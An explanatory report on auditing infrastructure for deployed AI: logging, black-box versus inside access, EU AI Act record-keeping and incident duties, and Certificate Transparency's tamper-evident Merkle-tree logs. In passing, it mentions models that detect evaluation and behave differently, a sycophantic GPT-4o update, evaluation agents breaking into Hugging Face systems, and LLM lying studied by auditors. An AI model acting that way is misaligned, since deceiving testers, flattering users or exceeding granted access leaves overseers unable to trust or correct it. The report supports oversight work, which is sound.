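# Auditing infrastructure for ongoing oversight of AI systems: logs, outside access and institutions

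## What it takes to watch an AI system from outside

An AI audit checks an AI system, or what a company says about it, against a stated standard. Companies audit their own systems, and external auditors (consultancies, researchers and regulators) audit them too. Most checking still happens once, before release. Testers give a finished model a set of tasks, score the results and publish a summary. Ongoing oversight means examining a system repeatedly or continuously while people use it, which requires equipment and rules that a single test doesn't. The software has to keep logs, which are automatic records of what the system received, did and returned. Someone outside the company needs permission to read the logs, and someone needs the power to act on what they contain. Together, these are called auditing infrastructure.

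### Why one test before release is not enough

AI systems change after release. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which was already in wide use, and the new version flattered its users and agreed with them too readily. The cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes the company's best explanation, which was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem in combination. The following month xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The cause was an edit to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts in front of every conversation. Such an edit does not change the model itself, so testing the model a week earlier would not have revealed the problem.

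The conditions in which an AI system is used also change. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that incoming data drift away from the training data, users adapt to the system's outputs, and people find uses that nobody planned for. Tests can also mislead, because the same input may produce different outputs on different runs, and because some models can detect when they are being evaluated and may therefore behave differently in ordinary use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes both problems.

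Oversight of some AI systems needs to begin before release, because companies run models in-house first, where they can already cause harm. In 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating other software.) There is little public documentation of such internal systems. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They included only products open to the public, and even for those they found no public information in 135 of 240 fields on safety.

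### Evaluation, monitoring, audit and investigation

People in the field often use four terms loosely when they talk about checking AI systems. An evaluation measures what a system can do, or tends to do, under conditions the tester sets. Monitoring measures a system already in use. An audit judges whether the system, or the company's claim about it, meets a stated standard. An incident investigation traces the causes of a harm or near miss.

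Participants in NIST's workshops asked, "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?", and NIST listed the question as open. The difference is mostly that an audit judges a system against a standard. Some US courts have used a tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool's false alarms fell disproportionately on Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool satisfied another definition of fairness, calibration, under which a given score means the same likelihood of reoffending in every group. Vadlamani and colleagues recount that both sides relied on the same data. More monitoring would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which standard of fairness to apply.

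An audit can still draw on monitoring. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes matching the frequency of checks to how quickly things change, with periodic deep reviews of how a company is organised, extra reviews when it makes a new technical or deployment decision, and continuous automated monitoring of how its systems behave.

### Five conditions

An outsider can oversee a system in use only if five conditions hold:

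1. A record exists of what the system did.
2. The record is complete, and nobody has altered it.
3. An outsider may see it.
4. The outsider can analyse it and is free to report the result.
5. Someone can act on the report.

The second condition, which is the easiest to take for granted, has two parts. The record must be unchanged since it was first written (integrity), and it must contain the relevant events (completeness). *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on agents, protects integrity with a hash-linked log, in which each entry carries a short fingerprint computed from the entry before, so that anyone who recomputes the chain can detect a later change. (A keeper who rebuilds the whole chain can evade this check; Certificate Transparency, the public log system for website certificates, is designed partly to catch such a keeper.) Hashing can't reveal an event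 that was never logged, so the proposal also sends every outward action of an agent through a single checkpoint, which records the action before allowing it. The EU AI Act requires automatic logs from high-risk systems but, as *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out, it does not require them to be tamper-evident.

The fourth condition includes time, computing power, skilled staff, and a contract that does not let the company remove findings. Audits differ so much on these points that some proposals grade them by assurance level, meaning how much confidence their results deserve.

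### One booking, several sets of records

Suppose that on 2 March a customer asks a travel company's AI agent for a return flight from Oslo to Lisbon and two nights in a hotel from 6 May, for no more than €600. The company built the agent but rents the underlying model from a vendor.

The agent is auditable if authorised people can reconstruct and verify what it did, both during the run and afterwards. A copy of its final message to the customer will not do for that. The log has to hold the inputs, each tool call (a request that the agent sends to other software) with its exact parameters, what came back, and what happened as a result. It should also hold the model's written reasoning: how it broke up the goal, which plans it rejected, and how the information it looked up affected its choices. That reasoning is useful evidence, though Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match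 the process that produced the action. Leaving the reasoning aside, the travel company's log might run like this:

| Time | Model version | Input | Tool call | Result | Approval | Who else holds a part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:02 | 4.1 | Customer's request | None | Plan: flights, then hotel | None needed | Model vendor: the request and the plan |
| 09:00:09 | 4.1 | The plan | Search flights, Oslo–Lisbon, 6–8 May | 14 fares, cheapest €310 | None needed | Airline: the search and the fares |
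| 09:00:31 | 4.1 | The fares | Search rooms, arrival "05/06", 2 nights | Room free at €120 a night | None needed | Hotel: the search, with the date as its system read it |
| 09:01:10 | 4.1 | Fare and room price | Show the offer to the customer | Offer of €550 shown | Customer accepts at 09:02:40 | Model vendor: the wording of the offer |
| 09:02:44 | 4.1 | The acceptance | Pay €550 | Payment accepted | Covered by the acceptance | Payment firm: the transaction |
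| 09:02:58 | 4.1 | Payment reference | Book flight and room | Two confirmation numbers | Covered by the acceptance | Airline and hotel: the bookings |

Every step succeeds, but when the customer arrives in Lisbon on 6 May, the hotel has no room for her. Its system puts the day before the month, so it read 05/06 as 5 June.

The records needed to trace an AI agent's mistake may be split among several companies. For example, a travel company's agent might send a hotel the date 05/06, resulting in a mistaken booking for June. The travel company can see the date its agent sent, and the hotel can see a valid booking. The model may have written the date in that form, or the travel company's own code may have converted it before sending it. Only the model's raw output can show which happened. The travel company may not have kept that output. The model's vendor may have, but it knows nothing about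 the hotel. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes this split in general terms. A vendor can log the input, output, time, session and account for each call to its model, but it can't see what the agent then does in the world. A business on the receiving end sees the action, but not the vendor or the account behind it.

Records of an error may be deleted before anyone notices it. The traveller found the error after 65 days, but in 2025 Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. They also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default.

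The entry "4.1" also leaves out how the model was deployed. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends linking the model version to a particular deployment, with its prompts, settings, tools and safety filters, and recording who approved the launch. An investigator could then find out, for example, whether someone had changed the date-handling prompt on 1 March.

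*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a single master log would be a valuable target for thieves, because it may contain the whole task, personal data that the agent retrieved and details of its access credentials. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests giving each party a separate view instead. The customer would see the consequential steps, an auditor would see versions, permissions and overrides, and an affected third party would see only the action that involved them, the reason given for it and the remedy. This design seems more realistic, although someone must still be able to combine the records after an accident.

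### Black-box and inside access

Black-box access lets an auditor only send inputs to a system and see the outputs. Inside access means access to staff or to non-public material: the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its internal activity as it runs, training records, logs or documents. An auditor's access usually depends on who the auditor is. In the scheme of Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's own teams have full access, hired auditors and regulators have partial access, and independent researchers and users have black-box access.

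*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for giving auditors more than black-box access. A black-box tester can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter and can miss a fault that only an unusual input triggers. A developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the flaw. An auditor with the weights can search for harmful inputs far more efficiently, or train the model a little further to see whether it has a hidden dangerous ability. An auditor with documents and training data can trace a fault to the decision that caused it. Companies object that this access could leak trade secrets. The paper proposes restricted interfaces, secure rooms on the company's premises, and confidentiality rules like those that already bind financial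 auditors.

Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, argued in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe, that audits are for determining whether something is going wrong, and that finding out why is a job for engineers. Her point is fair for audits but weaker for incident investigations, which exist to find causes. Her own method also needs more than the ability to send queries. She works from historical data on how a system treated actual people, which companies supply, sometimes because a regulator insists. An outsider cannot get these records of the system in use by querying it.

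Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying how far into a model each auditor could see, how many queries it had and how large the auditor was. In the first task, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for the larger auditors, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. In the second task, the auditor had to detect when the developer cheated by reporting the model's response to a different input. Auditors that saw only the final predictions did no better than chance, however many queries they had, and only a view further into the model helped. The third task was to spot lies by four large language models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, auditors with 100 transcripts and a view of one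 internal layer scored 0.92 on average, against 0.90 for auditors with 3,000 transcripts and no such view. Access to further layers added almost nothing. Even the best-equipped auditors fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie absent from their training.

The first two tasks used toy models with five input features, so the exact figures will not carry over to commercial systems. The coin-toss result matters more because it follows from the set-up, in which the cheating developer picks a plausible false answer that looks like any other from outside. An overseer who relies on a company to report its system's outputs needs an independent way to check the reports.

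### What practitioners say stands in the way

The NIST report is the broadest collection of obstacles to monitoring. Rao and colleagues began with 23 papers and then held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 people from universities, civil society and industry, and one with NIST's AI Consortium that drew 157. They give the total as "over 250", but these figures add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the remarks into themes. Excerpts from the literature, by then 87 papers, were sorted the same way. The organisers made no recordings, so the quotations come from notes. The report gives a well-organised account of what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't measure how common or serious each difficulty is, and its material predates the agent break-ins of 2026.

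The same five groups of obstacles came up whatever people were monitoring for. The first was a lack of trusted methods. Participants had no agreed standard for what to measure, and each incident database applies its own criteria. The second was poor visibility. Developers often do not know how people use their models unless the businesses that deploy them pass the information back, and companies' privacy commitments to their business customers can block the sharing of information. Third, participants complained that vendors added features faster than customers could arrange to monitor them. Fourth, they complained about how much money, computing power and qualified staff monitoring requires. The fifth group concerned incentives. Companies compete on speed, have little reason to report incidents, and hold information that would be useful to society but would make them look bad.

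An engineering problem underlies these, and it affects the Lisbon booking too. When a system runs across many machines and services, its logs are scattered across them, and communication delays make it impossible to capture the state of every agent at the same instant.

Standards and budgets can ease most of these problems. Incentives look harder to fix, because the company that keeps the log could be embarrassed by what is in it. Workshop participants asked how anyone could trust companies to monitor their own compliance. They also asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?", which NIST recorded as an open question.

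## The EU AI Act: a legal duty to keep logs

Companies have little reason to keep records that could embarrass them, so the EU AI Act makes some of those records compulsory. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its logging rules cover only high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, education, migration control and biometric identification. The second is AI used as a safety component in products regulated by the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. The AI agent that booked a Lisbon hotel for the wrong month is in neither group, so the Act would not require anyone to keep its log.

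Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. When a retailer screens job applications with a vendor's software, the vendor is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. National market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that polices the safety of ordinary products, enforce the rules.

### What the system has to record

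*Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime. The logs must help people notice when the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use. These purposes do not include explaining a decision to the person it affected. For most systems, Article 12 does not mention inputs, outputs or model versions, so the provider decides what counts as an event.

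Engineers have to turn the Act's logging duty into a specification. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends an inference log with an entry for each time the system produces an output, plus unique identifiers for the datasets and training runs behind the model. An investigator could use these records to trace a bad output back to the data. A provider that recorded far less could still argue that it had complied, and no authority has yet had to decide whether that argument is right.

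The Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watch list. The log must show at least when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. If the police stop somebody by mistake, an investigator can use the log to find the image, the database and the officers who verified the match. The required entries are a poor basis for measuring how often the system errs, because they leave out the faces that produced no match. They also leave out the match score, the threshold and the software version.

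### How long the log must last

Providers must keep automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. This rule appears in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, sets almost the same rule for deployers. Both rules apply only to logs under the company's control. If a vendor hosts the software that a retailer uses, the vendor may hold all the logs.

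*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies. However, they often lack proof that the policies cover their particular AI systems and that somebody knows how to retrieve the logs.

### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers, and to follow a written monitoring plan. Deployers must monitor the system in use. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the authority and stop using the system.

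This arrangement does not require providers to send monitoring data to an authority routinely, but they must report any "serious incident". The term covers harm to people's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, according to SpringLex's online copy of the law, *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*. The provider must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. The limit falls to 10 days if somebody may have died, and to two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority must act within seven days of being notified, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*.

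The provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes until it has told the authorities. This is a sensible way to preserve evidence, but the rule applies only after somebody has recognised an incident. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) raised this difficulty early, asking how companies could assess the reporting threshold uniformly. A crash is easy to recognise, which helps the US regulator that collects crash reports on automated vehicles. Discrimination in hiring usually shows up only when somebody compares many decisions, and the people best placed to do so work for the vendor or the employer.

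### What authorities can demand

Article 21 requires a provider to give a national authority the automatic logs under its control if the authority makes a reasoned request. The European Commission's text of *Article 74* also gives the authority full access to the provider's documentation and to the training, validation and testing datasets, where relevant and as far as its task requires. The authority can do much of this remotely, through a software interface.

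The authority can obtain source code only if it shows that it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and that tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents have failed or proved insufficient. Neither article mentions access to the model's weights, which Casper and colleagues argued for. The authority must keep everything it obtains confidential.

A body that protects fundamental rights, such as a national equality body, can also obtain this material, mostly by asking the market surveillance authority. The authority must pass on what the body needs for its work and, if necessary, request it from the provider or deployer. The body keeps any power it already has to question companies directly.

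The European Commission's AI Office oversees large language models and other general-purpose models under separate rules. Article 91 lets the Office demand documents and information from the model's maker. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model if those are insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. It may request access through a software interface or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a company that fails to provide it, as Blue Note Logic's *Power to conduct evaluations* explains. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the power takes effect.

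These powers are strong for examining a model as it is now but weaker for finding out what it did in the past, because the logging duties in Articles 12 and 19 apply to high-risk systems and not to the general-purpose models inside them.

### The 2026 changes

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, amended the Act six days before most of it was due to apply. The omnibus widened the AI Office's role by giving it sole charge of supervising most AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Other authorities still supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing, courts and some financial services. For the systems in its charge, the Office may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order a company to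 explain its system. It may also order a company to retain data and documents, and may appoint independent auditors to help it monitor compliance. A company that resists an inspection ordered by formal decision faces daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

The retention order matters most for logs. It can stop a company from deleting records once the Office takes an interest, but it can't recover records already deleted.

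The same regulation postponed the duties that would create the records:

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Logging, retention, deployers' duties and access to logs (Articles 12, 19, 21, 26), for Annex III uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles, for AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2028 |
| Monitoring, incident reports and authorities' general access (Articles 72–74) | 2 August 2026 |
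| Powers over general-purpose models (Articles 91–92) | 2 August 2026 |

The monitoring and incident duties in the third row seem to have no systems to apply to until December 2027, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. The regulation does not state this explicitly, but the dates are hard to read any other way.

A system already on the market on the starting date comes under the Act's high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a vendor that lawfully sold one copy in November 2027 may keep selling identical copies. This gives vendors an incentive to launch before the starting date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Vendors update hosted software frequently, so whether it stays exempt will depend largely on whether a new underlying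 language model counts as a significant change in design.

The EU's legislators gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay, along with the slow creation of national authorities. The law presumes that a company complies if it follows a harmonised standard, which is a detailed specification. The international standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was still a draft in 2025. So was the European one, prEN 18229-1, which also covers transparency and human oversight. In July 2026 the omnibus still described the standards for high-risk systems, as a group, as delayed. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template that companies need not use.

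### A rejected applicant complains after seven months

Suppose a vendor launches a CV-screening tool in January 2028, after the hiring rules have begun to apply. The tool uses a language model that the vendor rents from another company. A retailer buys the tool and uses it to reject an applicant on 1 March. In early October, the applicant learns that several other applicants over 50 were also rejected, and she complains to the national authority.

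What the authority can reconstruct depends on how the vendor designed the tool. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with developers and compliance staff at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the Act's requirements into a checklist for such tools. They chose the hardest case, in which the vendor uses another company's model at several stages of the recruitment process without retraining it. Article 12 leaves open a question about the log at each of the five stages in their pipeline.

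1. Parsing extracts facts from the CV. If the log holds only the extracted facts, nobody can tell that the software missed a qualification. Should it keep the original as well?
2. Representation learning turns the text into lists of numbers. The numbers mean little without the exact model version that produced them.
3. Scoring compares the applicant with the job description, either by a mathematical measure of similarity or by asking the language model for a recommendation. If it was a recommendation, the investigator needs the full prompt and the raw answer.
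4. Shortlisting ranks the applicants. One person's rank depends on everybody else's score, so explaining her rejection may mean keeping personal data about the others.
5. A human recruiter makes the final decision. Did the recruiter open her application, or only the ones at the top of the list?

Punzi and colleagues observe that older tools, which count weighted keywords, are comparatively transparent but poor at capturing meaning. They have not yet evaluated their proposed checklist empirically.

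By October the records might stand as follows.

| Record | Who holds it | Required retention | State in October | Who can demand it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic log of the screening | Vendor, retailer or both | At least six months | May be gone since 1 September | National authority |
| Prompt to the language model and its raw answer | Model company, and the vendor if it saved a copy | None for the model company under Articles 12 and 19 | May be gone since spring | National authority, from the vendor |
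| CV and extracted facts | Retailer, perhaps also the vendor | None in the AI Act beyond the log | Depends on other law | National authority; the applicant, under data protection law |
| Recruiter's notes | Retailer | None under Articles 12 and 19 | Depends on the retailer | National authority |
| Technical documentation | Vendor | Ten years after the system goes on the market | Available | National authority |

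So the authority can count on learning how the vendor designed the tool and tested it before launch, but it may learn nothing about what the tool did to this applicant, even if everyone followed the law. The authority could still argue that six months is only a minimum, and that a "period appropriate to the intended purpose" of a hiring tool should last until the deadline for bringing a discrimination claim. That is a good argument, but the vendor will have set its deletion schedule long before anyone tests the argument.

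The retailer must tell the applicant that it used a high-risk system on her application. Article 86 also entitles her to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects her, but without the log the retailer may have little to base that explanation on. The AI Act gives her no right to see the log itself. If her complaint reveals a breach of equality law, the breach may count as a serious incident. The vendor, which has already deleted its records of the event, would then have 15 days to report it.

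The vendor is responsible for the tool's compliance but may know little about the language model it rents. Punzi and colleagues warn that this can keep the vendor from collecting the evidence it needs, which in turn harms the retailer and the applicant. The Act requires the vendor and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement the information and technical access needed for compliance. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) note in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that the omnibus put breaches of this duty in the same penalty band as breaches of providers' duties, with a maximum of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Their research suggests that dependence on suppliers is easy to overlook. They drew 43 requirements for audits of AI robustness from 74 academic works and put them to 128 practitioners, whose comments led them to add one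 more, on external components and the supply chain.

If a national authority has made every appropriate effort to get information about the model and failed, it can ask the AI Office for help. The European Commission's text of *Article 75* gives the Office 30 days to supply the information the Office considers relevant. If the vendor had built its own model, the Office would supervise the vendor while the national authority still supervised the retailer, so her complaint would involve both bodies.

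### What developers log now

If the law lets developers decide what to log, their habits matter. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) examined 85 machine-learning projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They chose projects whose code or discussions showed some concern for responsible AI, and looked for uses of 20 software libraries that measure or improve privacy, fairness, explainability and security. Of 5,733 calls to these libraries, 5,120 concerned privacy and only 118 concerned fairness. They also read a sample of 382 issue discussions, in which developers report bugs and request features, and only 31 dealt with responsible AI.

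The projects commonly logged technical performance, such as the size of a model's prediction errors. They did not log measures of responsible AI: whether groups receive different results, how strong the privacy protection is, or how much each input contributed to a prediction. Foalem and colleagues drew up a scheme of what developers should record and asked practitioners to comment. Only 22 replied, 0.8% of those invited, so the survey is weak evidence for the scheme. The code analysis is stronger evidence, although GitHub projects are not the commercial products that the Act covers, and a few projects could account for most of the privacy calls. The developers had already shown an interest in responsible AI, so others probably log less.

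An auditor could calculate fairness afterwards from a log of individual decisions if someone had recorded each applicant's group. Age is usually easy to find in a CV, but ethnicity and disability are harder to obtain because data protection law restricts their use. The omnibus lets providers and deployers process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided no other party gets access and the company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. These conditions protect applicants, but they also seem to prevent an external auditor from repeating the company's calculation on the same data.

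### Access on request

The Act gives authorities access to logs on a reasoned request but not through a live feed, and there is a respectable case for that limit. A live feed from every hiring tool in Europe would give the state a continuous record of who had applied for which job. It would also expose vendors' prompts and scoring methods to more people and gather a large amount of personal data where a single theft could take it. Authorities would need staff to review the feed, too. The slow creation of national authorities helped to delay the Act, and the omnibus calls on the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise. An authority that is still being set up or is short of such staff would gain little from millions of log entries a day.

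Access on request works only if an authority has a reason to ask. That reason will usually come from a complaint or the company's own incident report, but rejected applicants rarely know how others fared, and the company decides, at least at first, whether an event was serious enough to report. A live feed would help, but authorities could also inspect random samples of logs or require regular statistics on outcomes by group, both of which would intrude much less on privacy. A minimum retention period of two or three years would have helped the applicant in the example more than a live feed, though the vendor would need some extra storage and personal data would be exposed for longer.

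Outside researchers have less access to logs than authorities do. The AI Act gives them no general right to logs, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms. Some difference between the two laws is reasonable, because hiring logs are more sensitive than most public posts. But researchers and journalists often notice patterns across many companies that an authority acting on complaints one at a time may miss. The AI Office can appoint outsiders as experts or auditors, but information it collects under its new supervisory powers may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act. An academic who read a company's logs for the Office therefore could not freely use them in her own research.

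## Certificate Transparency: logs that outsiders can check for tampering

The EU AI Act lets authorities ask for logs but gives most outsiders no right to see them. The web has a more open system called Certificate Transparency, a public record of the certificates used to verify websites' identities. Anyone may download the record and check that nobody has changed an old entry. Engineers at Google published the design in 2013. Two years earlier, a break-in at a Dutch company had shown that a company's own logs are of little use once an intruder controls them.

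### Website certificates and the DigiNotar break-in

When somebody visits google.com, the browser must tell Google from an impostor. The site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to google.com. The signature comes from a certificate authority, an organisation that is supposed to check that the applicant controls the domain. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of authorities whose signatures they accept. In 2011 any authority on the list could sign a certificate for practically any website, so a break-in at one small authority put nearly all of them at risk.

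The security firm Fox-IT investigated the break-in at DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate authority, and published its final report as *Black Tulip* (2012). The intruder entered the network on 17 June 2011, reached the certificate-issuing servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the intrusion. But it had missed a certificate for google.com, which somebody used for weeks to intercept traffic meant for Google from roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran. That certificate became public knowledge on 28 August, when its contents appeared online.

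Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others. DigiNotar had kept most of its logs on the servers the intruder took over, and the investigators found evidence of tampering, so they could draw only tentative conclusions from suspicious entries and none from their absence. Nobody could reliably tell genuine certificates from false ones, so industry standards required revoking every certificate the affected authorities had issued. DigiNotar went bankrupt. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticises the company for not immediately telling its customers or the government about the attack.

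### Public logs, monitors and browsers

Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, proposed to put every certificate in public view. The process has four steps:

1. The authority sends each certificate to one or more public logs, usually just before issuing it.
2. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which commits the operator to adding the certificate within a fixed period.
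3. The website presents the timestamp together with its certificate. The specification tells browsers to reject any certificate that lacks one.
4. Monitors, which anyone can run, download each new entry. A company can use one to look for certificates in its own name that it never ordered.

Log operators are not allowed to restrict who downloads the entries or passes them on. In 2021 the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards, replaced the original specification with *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, which kept the same aims.

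Step 3 makes the logs complete. An attacker would prefer to keep a false certificate out of the log, but a browser that follows the specification won't accept it without a timestamp. If this system had existed in 2011, DigiNotar's intruder would have had to publish the google.com certificate where Google could find it, or hold a certificate that browsers refused. The logs can't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, though, and it is up to the monitors to identify which certificates are false.

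### Hashes, chains and trees

Log operators could cheat too, so the design lets outsiders check their work. The basic tool is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Certificate Transparency uses SHA-256, whose fingerprints are 32 bytes long. Changing one comma gives a completely different fingerprint, and the function is designed so that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same fingerprint.

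The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, like the one in *Law at the Speed of AI*, where each fingerprint also covers the one before it:

fingerprint(n) = hash(entry(n), fingerprint(n − 1))

But checking it takes a lot of work. To confirm that a log of a billion certificates contains a particular one, an outsider may have to recompute hundreds of millions of fingerprints.

A Merkle tree cuts this down to a few dozen. The operator hashes each entry, joins the fingerprints in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until a single fingerprint, the root, is left. With eight entries, A to H, the tree looks like this:

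```
                    root
                /          \
           ABCD              EFGH
          /    \            /    \
        AB      CD        EF      GH
       /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
      A    B  C    D    E    F  G    H
```

Suppose an outsider has certificate C and the root, and wants to know whether C is in the log. The operator supplies three fingerprints: D, AB and EFGH. The outsider then does the following:

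1. Hash certificate C.
2. Combine the result with D to get CD.
3. Combine AB with CD to get ABCD.
4. Combine ABCD with EFGH to get the root.

If the answer matches the root, C is in the log. An operator who had left C out would have to invent three fingerprints that led to the same root, which the hash function makes infeasible. The three fingerprints are called an inclusion proof. Doubling the size of the log adds one layer to the tree and one fingerprint to the proof, so a log of eight entries (2³) needs three fingerprints, and a log of a billion (slightly less than 2³⁰) needs thirty, or 960 bytes.

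A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries at the end of the log. If the log held A to D yesterday and holds A to H today, the operator supplies the fingerprint EFGH. The outsider combines it with yesterday's root, ABCD, and checks that the result matches today's root. If yesterday's log ran from A to F instead, the operator supplies three fingerprints: ABCD, EF and GH. The first two must combine to give yesterday's root, and all three must combine to give today's. For a log of a billion entries, a consistency proof never needs more than 31 fingerprints.

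### An operator with two logs

A dishonest operator could keep two trees and show the victim's browser the one with a false google.com certificate, while showing Google's monitor the one without it. Both trees would pass every check described so far, because a proof only ties entries to a particular root.

As a defence, the operator must sign each root, along with the number of entries and the time. Monitors fetch the latest signed root, check the signature, download the new entries, rebuild the tree and confirm that it gives the same root. They then compare their signed roots with those that other users of the log received. Two different roots for the same number of entries show that the operator has presented conflicting versions of the log. If the numbers differ, the monitors can ask for a consistency proof, which the operator can't produce for conflicting trees. Because the operator signed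 both roots, it can't deny issuing them.

This works only if people make the comparison, which Laurie and colleagues called "gossip" and whose details they left to a later document. They also noted a privacy problem, since a browser that asks a log about one certificate reveals which site its user is visiting. They suggested asking through a trusted third party or asking about a batch of certificates at once.

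### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

The internet company Cloudflare runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that translates website names into numerical addresses. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for that address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Someone with one of these certificates who could also redirect a user's traffic might have posed as the service and seen which websites the user looked up.

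In *Incident Report*, Zhang (2025) reported several of the certificates on a public security mailing list on 3 September 2025, when three were still valid. Cloudflare heard about them through the Certificate Transparency mailing list and its own vulnerability reporting program. According to the news site Particle.news, which summarized Cloudflare's account, by the next day all twelve had been revoked and Microsoft had begun to block them. Fina said it had issued them for testing and had since destroyed the keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Cloudflare found no evidence of abuse.

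Outsiders caught the error, and Microsoft could act on it by blocking Fina's certificates, which Windows and the Edge browser accepted by default, according to Cyber Security News. But the earliest certificate was about a year and a half old by then. Certera's *TLS Certificate Slip-Up on 1.1.1.1*, a post by a company that sells certificates, says Cloudflare admitted that it had failed to monitor its own Certificate Transparency alerts. Even a large security company can overlook certificates in its own name, so a public log doesn't guarantee that the right person is checking it.

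### Tamper-evident logs for AI

Several proposals from 2026 apply the same tools to AI. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* describes a log with three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of code attached to a company's training and deployment software report each event as it happens. When managers approve a launch or waive a safety control, they add an entry with their reasons and any conditions. The storage layer links the entries in a hash chain. The third layer lets an auditor recheck the chain and retrieve, for example, all the entries for one deployment in March.

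The paper describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Even with a full log, investigators would have to work out why the chatbot gave bad advice, because the log shows the order of events but not their causes. The paper comes with a small working Python library but no measurements of its overhead.

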